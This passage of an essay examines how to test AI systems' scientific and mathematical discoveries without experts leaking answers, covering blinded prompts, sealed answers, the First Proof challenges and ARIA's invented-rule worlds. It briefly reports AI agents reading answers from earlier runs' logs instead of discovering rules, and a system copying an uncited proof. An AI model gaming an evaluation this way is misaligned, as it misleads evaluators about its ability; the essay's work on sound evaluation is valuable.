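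There is no sign that Alpöge guided the search. Tao says the geometric explanation came after the counterexample, and Mathew told Fortune that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Still, Alpöge may have known more than he put in a short announcement. His prompts and the model's replies would show whether he guided the search and how many other approaches he tried first.

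#### Choosing the question

Mathew's suggestion was also a human contribution. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He argued that finding the right question takes a brilliant mathematician.

Keller had posed the question 87 years earlier, so Mathew only had to suspect that a famous problem was worth trying. That judgement was useful, but it gave no information about the form of the map. The suggestion would be more impressive if this was the only problem Alpöge tried than if it was one of fifty.

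### Test conditions and the claim about echoes

In July 2025, when AI companies were announcing medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Tao warned in a series of posts that an AI's ability depends heavily on the conditions of the test, and so isn't a single quantity.

Tao asked readers to imagine an Olympiad team leader who changes the rules for the students. The leader could give them days instead of hours, reword the problems, let them work together, and point them towards promising methods. The leader could then submit only the best solution, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Under these conditions, students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold. Tao therefore advised against comparing AI systems with each other, or with people, unless the tests were controlled and someone other than the companies had chosen the conditions.

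His list separates conditions that discussions of hints tend to treat as one. OpenAI published its unit distance prompt, which doesn't recommend a method. The announcement gives less information about selection, so readers don't know how many other problems the model failed to solve. Lupsasca published his conversation about the black hole, including the warm-up and the failed first attempt. For the Jacobian counterexample, the wording of the prompt, the hints and the number of attempts are all uncertain.

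Selection and extra time can make a model look more reliable than it is, but they can't put an unknown answer into a prompt. The claim that AI discoveries only repeat what is in the prompt fails for the unit distance proof, because the prompt's readers believed the result to be false. The claim also looks doubtful for the Jacobian counterexample, though there is much less evidence in that case. If the unit distance proof repeated anything, it was the published literature on number fields, which was available to every mathematician who had tried the problem.

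Experts gave a lot of help with the black hole symmetries and the gluon formula, so those results were not the work of a model alone. But this kind of help is becoming less necessary. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, reports that the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour "with no serious mathematical input from me".

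## How can a test of AI discovery be blinded?

In a blinded test, the people who could pass on the answer don't know it, so nobody has to rely on a questioner's own account of how much he helped. Such an account is weak evidence. Gowers says he gave ChatGPT no serious mathematical input, and he is probably right, but Schillings would have said much the same about his dealings with Hans.

To blind his test, Pfungst needed only a card that the questioner couldn't see. A research question is harder to blind because somebody has to write it, run the model and judge the reply, and knowing the answer can affect each of these steps. The ecologist who knows why the trout contain so much mercury could deal with this as follows.

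### Writing the question without the answer

The safest time to write the question is before anyone knows the answer. If the ecologist had asked the model the question in the first week of the project and left the replies unread until the fieldwork was over, nothing the team learned later could have led it to hint at beavers in the prompt or leave out the silver mine. The laboratory would have to do this for every question it starts on, including those it never solves. If it kept only the solved ones, it would be testing the model only on questions that turned out to have a neat answer.

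Since the ecologist already knows the answer, someone who hasn't heard about the result has to write the prompt, such as a lake scientist at another university. The ecologist should choose the background material by a rule, such as including every paper about the valley and every field note from before the team suspected the beavers. That keeps the silver mine in the material. The ecologist also shouldn't edit the prompt, because a remark like "you might mention the wildlife" would undo the blinding. Two or three people who don't know the result should write separate prompts, since any one of them may mention the beavers by chance.

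### Sealing the answer and fixing the rules

Before anyone runs the model, the ecologist writes down the answer and seals it, so that they can't later adjust it to fit the model's reply. One way to seal it is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file containing the answer. Changing one letter changes the string, so when the ecologist later releases the file, anyone can check that it is the original. The file should also contain random text, or people could try guesses such as "beavers" until the string matched.

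The sealed file should also define what counts as a match. In the mercury example, a reply might have to include both the flooding behind a beaver dam and the bacteria that produce methylmercury in the flooded soil. If Penadés and Costa had done this, they would have decided in advance whether "different tails" was enough, or whether Co-Scientist also had to work out that heads and tails meet outside the cell.

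The ecologist then registers a public plan that lists the exact prompts, the model version, the tools the model may use and the number of runs. If the model returns five hypotheses, the plan must specify whether the right one has to come first or can appear anywhere on the list. A fixed plan stops the testers from rewriting the prompt until it works or ending the test at the first success.

A script sends the prompts and saves the replies, and nobody reads the replies until the last run has finished. If the system needs several turns, the script sends the same message each time, such as "continue". This prevents an experimenter from unintentionally steering the system away from a wrong answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

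The judges should know the subject but not the answer. They compare each reply with a list containing the sealed answer and several decoys, which are other plausible explanations, such as the silver mine or the age of the fish, written in the same style and level of detail. The judges decide which explanation the reply matches, if any. A reply is too vague to count if they match it to a decoy as readily as to the real answer. This procedure guards against the bias of the veterinary students, who saw friendlier behaviour in pigs they believed to be sociable. The judges shouldn't know which prompt produced a reply either, so somebody has to remove any passages that repeat the question.

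Finally, the ecologist publishes every prompt and every run, including the failures. Logs and code helped an auditing model find flaws in AI-written research that it often missed when it had only the finished papers. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code.

### Comparing prompts and readers

This procedure measures how well the model does without the expert. To find out how much the expert's wording adds, the testers also have to run the expert's prompt, and a few other comparisons help to interpret the result:

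| Who answers | Prompt | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Neutral | Often right | It doesn't need the expert's hints |
| The model | Expert's | Right much more often than with the neutral prompt | The expert's wording helps |
| The model | Expert's, with a false hint | Often gives the false answer | It follows hints without checking them |
| A weak model | Expert's | Often right | The prompt gives away most of the answer |
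| Scientists from another field | Expert's | Often right | The prompt gives away most of the answer |

Suppose chemists who have never studied lakes read "Beavers returned to the valley" and "Name the animal and the process". If most of them answer that beaver dams flooded the soil, the prompt gave the answer away. The chemists and the weak model should also try the neutral prompt, which lacks the hint, because the question may just be easy. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using 13 of Erdős's problems that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's AI agent for mathematics, had answered correctly. Given the same prompts, Gemini Deep Think, a simpler system built on the same model, solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computing. One of the prompts only stated the problem as Erdős and a co-author had published it, so a second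 system's success needn't mean that an expert gave hints.

The chemists' failure doesn't show that the prompt is free of hints, though. The word "methylmercury" helps only a reader who knows where the substance forms, and a strong model may know this even when a chemist from another field doesn't.

### Twelve hits against three

Suppose the model explains the mercury in 12 of 20 runs with the ecologist's prompt and in 3 of 20 with the neutral one. The ecologist's prompt makes success four times as likely, so the hint provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the prompts made no difference.

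There are 15 hits in 40 runs. If the prompts were equally good, chance alone would decide how those 15 hits fell between the two groups of 20. The probability that exactly 12 of them would fall in the ecologist's group is:

C(20, 12) × C(20, 3) ÷ C(40, 15) ≈ 0.0036

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the probabilities of 13, 14 and 15 gives about 0.004. A two-sided test also counts results in which the neutral prompt comes out ahead by just as much, so the p-value is twice this, about 0.008. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but the size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates is about 1.3 to 12, or 0.4 to 3.6 bits.

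Another few hundred runs would narrow that range, but only for these two prompts about this lake. Beavers may be an unusually strong hint, or the naive questioner may have written an unusually poor prompt. Repeating the same two prompts can't show whether either is true.

A better use of the same 40 runs would be to test eight unrelated problems, each with its own expert and its own naive questioner. Each problem would get five runs, with two or three for each prompt. If the expert's prompt did better on all eight problems, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^8, again about 0.008, but this result would be evidence about experts' prompts in general. The estimate for any single problem would be very rough, so a large study would ideally have many problems and many runs of each.

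### First Proof's sealed answers

Mathematicians have carried out much of this procedure. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less, but had not published the answers or presented them in talks. They posted the answers encrypted and released the key about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions on any AI system.

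The authors had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They asked each question once, without follow-up messages, though they expected that some back-and-forth would have produced better answers. They opted out of sharing their chats for training, but Google still kept the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Secrecy was hard to achieve even with these precautions, and Feng's team later noted that a sketch of the solution to one question was already online.

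The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts but didn't control how they used their models. The two best-known entries were quite different. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. OpenAI's staff used a model that was still in training. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising earlier, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

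None of this could have leaked the sealed answers, because OpenAI's staff didn't have them. But a mathematician can often recognise a promising strategy before knowing whether it works, so the staff may still have contributed to the proofs. The entry is good evidence of what the model and its users could do together, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

Google DeepMind pasted the ten problems into Aletheia word for word and sent no further mathematical messages. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that Aletheia offered solutions to six problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts they consulted accepted all six, although two of the seven who read the solution to Problem 8 did not accept it. To show that Aletheia hadn't seen the official answers, they emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before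 the deadline.

Even this entry involved some human choice. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia and used their own expertise to pick a preferred solution to each problem. One version had solved four problems and the other five, counting Problem 8, so choosing between them added one or two to the score. They read the rules as allowing this, but warned that selecting among attempts can give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability. They also wondered whether asking an AI to clarify a step counts as help. Referees do this routinely, but knowing which step to ask about takes expertise.

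### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems and four systems, all of which used publicly available models. Each system received the problems as text files and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human contact. Before the test, the problems' contributors wrote down how their own proofs worked and how hard they thought their problems were. About 30 specialists then refereed the solutions, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names.

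A solution passed if the editors, going by the referees' reports, judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of server errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved the problem otherwise. Technical faults also disrupted Momus. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

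These results are much better evidence about hints than either company's entry in February. Nobody could steer the systems or choose among their answers, and three of the four still solved at least half of the problems they answered. The contributors had also screened the problems on several models, and none of those models solved any of the final ten, so the test probably understates how well AI does on the ordinary steps of a proof.

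However, the people who wrote the problems knew the answers. Four of the ten problems state the result to prove. For example, Richard Schwartz's problem about an object related to the Möbius strip is to prove that a certain limit is √3, so nobody had to discover that number. Four others are neutral yes-or-no questions. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to two of them, which it would hardly have done if the problems had stated the right one.

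A neutral question can be hard for people too. Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain geometric object is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. He and his co-authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement in favour of contractibility. When they then looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately. All four AI systems found a counterexample without a hint about whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

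Schwartz's problem also shows that blinding doesn't make a solution original. He had solved a similar problem in an earlier paper and reworded this one so that an AI couldn't apply the published result directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof, and two never cited his paper. One of them copied his labels, B, T, D and H, and followed parts of the paper line by line. By contrast, ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random processes impressed the referees and differed from the contributors' own proof, so a hint based on that proof would not have led to it.

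The referees didn't know which system had written a solution, but some may have known the official answer. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called it "pretty shocking" that a solution to his problem cited other papers but not his. Knowing the answer matters less in mathematics than it would in biology, because referees can check a proof without comparing it to the official one.

### Worlds with invented rules

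A research funder can avoid the shortage of secret answers by inventing a world and its laws. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, did this in 2026. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so knowing real science doesn't reveal them and may even mislead. The paper's AI scientist, Albert, can run experiments with three to six simulated instruments for up to 24 hours before submitting a theory.

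Albert did best when it ran on the newest models. In the chemistry world, it found all five rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These count as discoveries because no document the models had read contained the rules.

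But in the first runs, the agents could see logs from earlier attempts, and some agents read the answers there instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence to anyone trying to solve a problem, but they then isolated each run from the others. A tester therefore has to check every file the system can open, as well as the wording of the question.

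The scoring was generous in two ways. Albert lost no points for wrong rules, so it could gain by guessing, and Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world. A model that finds one, two or three rules equally often averages two per run, but its best of three runs averages about 2.7. The designers also knew the rules when they chose the instruments, and providing a thermometer suggests that temperature matters. They could test for such hints by adding instruments that measure nothing relevant.

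### Keeping a record of who did what

Many discoveries come out of ordinary work with no blinded test planned, but a good record can still show what the people contributed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists the main human messages and AI replies in order, with a link to the full text. They also classify results as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous.

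One card covers a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in number theory. A person asked Aletheia to calculate them for one family of cases, then for a second and a third, and all three answers were correct. Feng and colleagues classify the result as essentially autonomous. Readers can use the card to check this judgement and perhaps qualify it, because the person's choice of which family to start with is a little like the warm-up that helped GPT-5 Pro with the black hole equation.

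Another card, for a generalisation of one of Erdős's problems, records a much more even exchange between people and AI. Aletheia solved the original problem. People then proved a broader version and asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one with only a rough argument, and the people extended it and wrote the rigorous proof. A headline crediting AI with the theorem would have left out most of these steps.

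Cards describe successes, so readers also need to know about the failures. Feng's team provided these for a run of Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and the team could settle whether 200 of them were right:

- 137 were fundamentally wrong.
- 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend.
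- 13 answered the question he meant to ask.

Nine of those 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature already. The other four were new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. Someone who heard only about those four would have a very different impression of Aletheia's reliability.

Mathematicians also keep a public list of AI results on Erdős's problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it contains about 60 results with no significant human involvement and no known earlier solution, and roughly twice as many classed as collaborations between people and AI. The information in such lists usually comes from the participants, who can report the messages they sent but not the hints they gave without noticing, so the full prompts are more useful than the list's labels.

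### Co-Scientist's half-blinded ratings

Google's Co-Scientist has also been tested with some blinding. Gottweis and colleagues had experts compare its proposals with those of three other AI models on 11 open research problems. In a figure caption, they describe the evaluation as "blinded" and the experts as "independent", but according to the main text, the raters were the same experts who had set the problems.

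Hiding the names of the systems would have stopped the raters from favouring Google's, but they could still have favoured their own ideas. When the experts set the problems, they also wrote down their best guesses at the solutions, so each may have preferred whichever proposal came closest to their own guess. They can't have leaked the true answers, which nobody knew, but any slant in how they posed a problem could have pushed the models towards their guess, which they might then have rewarded. Using raters from the same field who had neither set the problems nor seen the guesses would have avoided this.

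The result was also weak evidence that Co-Scientist was better than the other systems. The experts ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. With only 11 problems, a system that was no better than the others would do at least this well about 40% of the time. Co-Scientist also received the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that the study was too small for reliable conclusions.

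### What blinding costs

A naive questioner may leave out something the model needs. The lake scientist might not know that the trout in both lakes are the same age, and the model could then waste its effort on a difference in age. If it failed for that reason, we would learn little about its ability. Some of the medical conversations failed in a similar way, because the patient hadn't mentioned an important symptom. One remedy is to let the model ask for facts. An assistant who doesn't know the answer could look them up in a file of everything the team had recorded before its discovery, and reply "not known" to anything else.

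Suitable questions with secret answers are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year, and they didn't consider their first ten enough for a proper benchmark. In laboratory science, each answer may take years of experiments, and the team will want to publish it quickly. Delaying publication by a few months is a lot to ask of a young researcher whose next job depends on the paper.

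Feng's team calls research problems "single use", because any system with web access can look up the answer after publication. Before then, testers can run a question as many times as they like, provided that the AI company doesn't keep the text. For the second round of First Proof, contributors did their preliminary tests through a service that retained no data. A laboratory could run the neutral prompt, the expert's prompt and the prompt with the false hint in one week and publish its paper the next week.

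Testers can also blind a study of how useful an AI system is to scientists. Some scientists will fairly object that the tests described so far are artificial for this purpose, since Peltz used his knowledge of the field to write his prompt for Co-Scientist, and hardly anyone would use such a system in silence for 24 hours. Testers could instead let researchers who don't know the answer talk to the model as much as they want, give another group the same time without it, and compare how many in each group solve the problem. The researchers could use all their skill without being able to steer the model towards a result they already had.

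Open problems in mathematics need far fewer of these precautions, because there is no known answer to hide. It is usually enough to publish the full prompt, any later messages, and the number of attempts on that problem and others.
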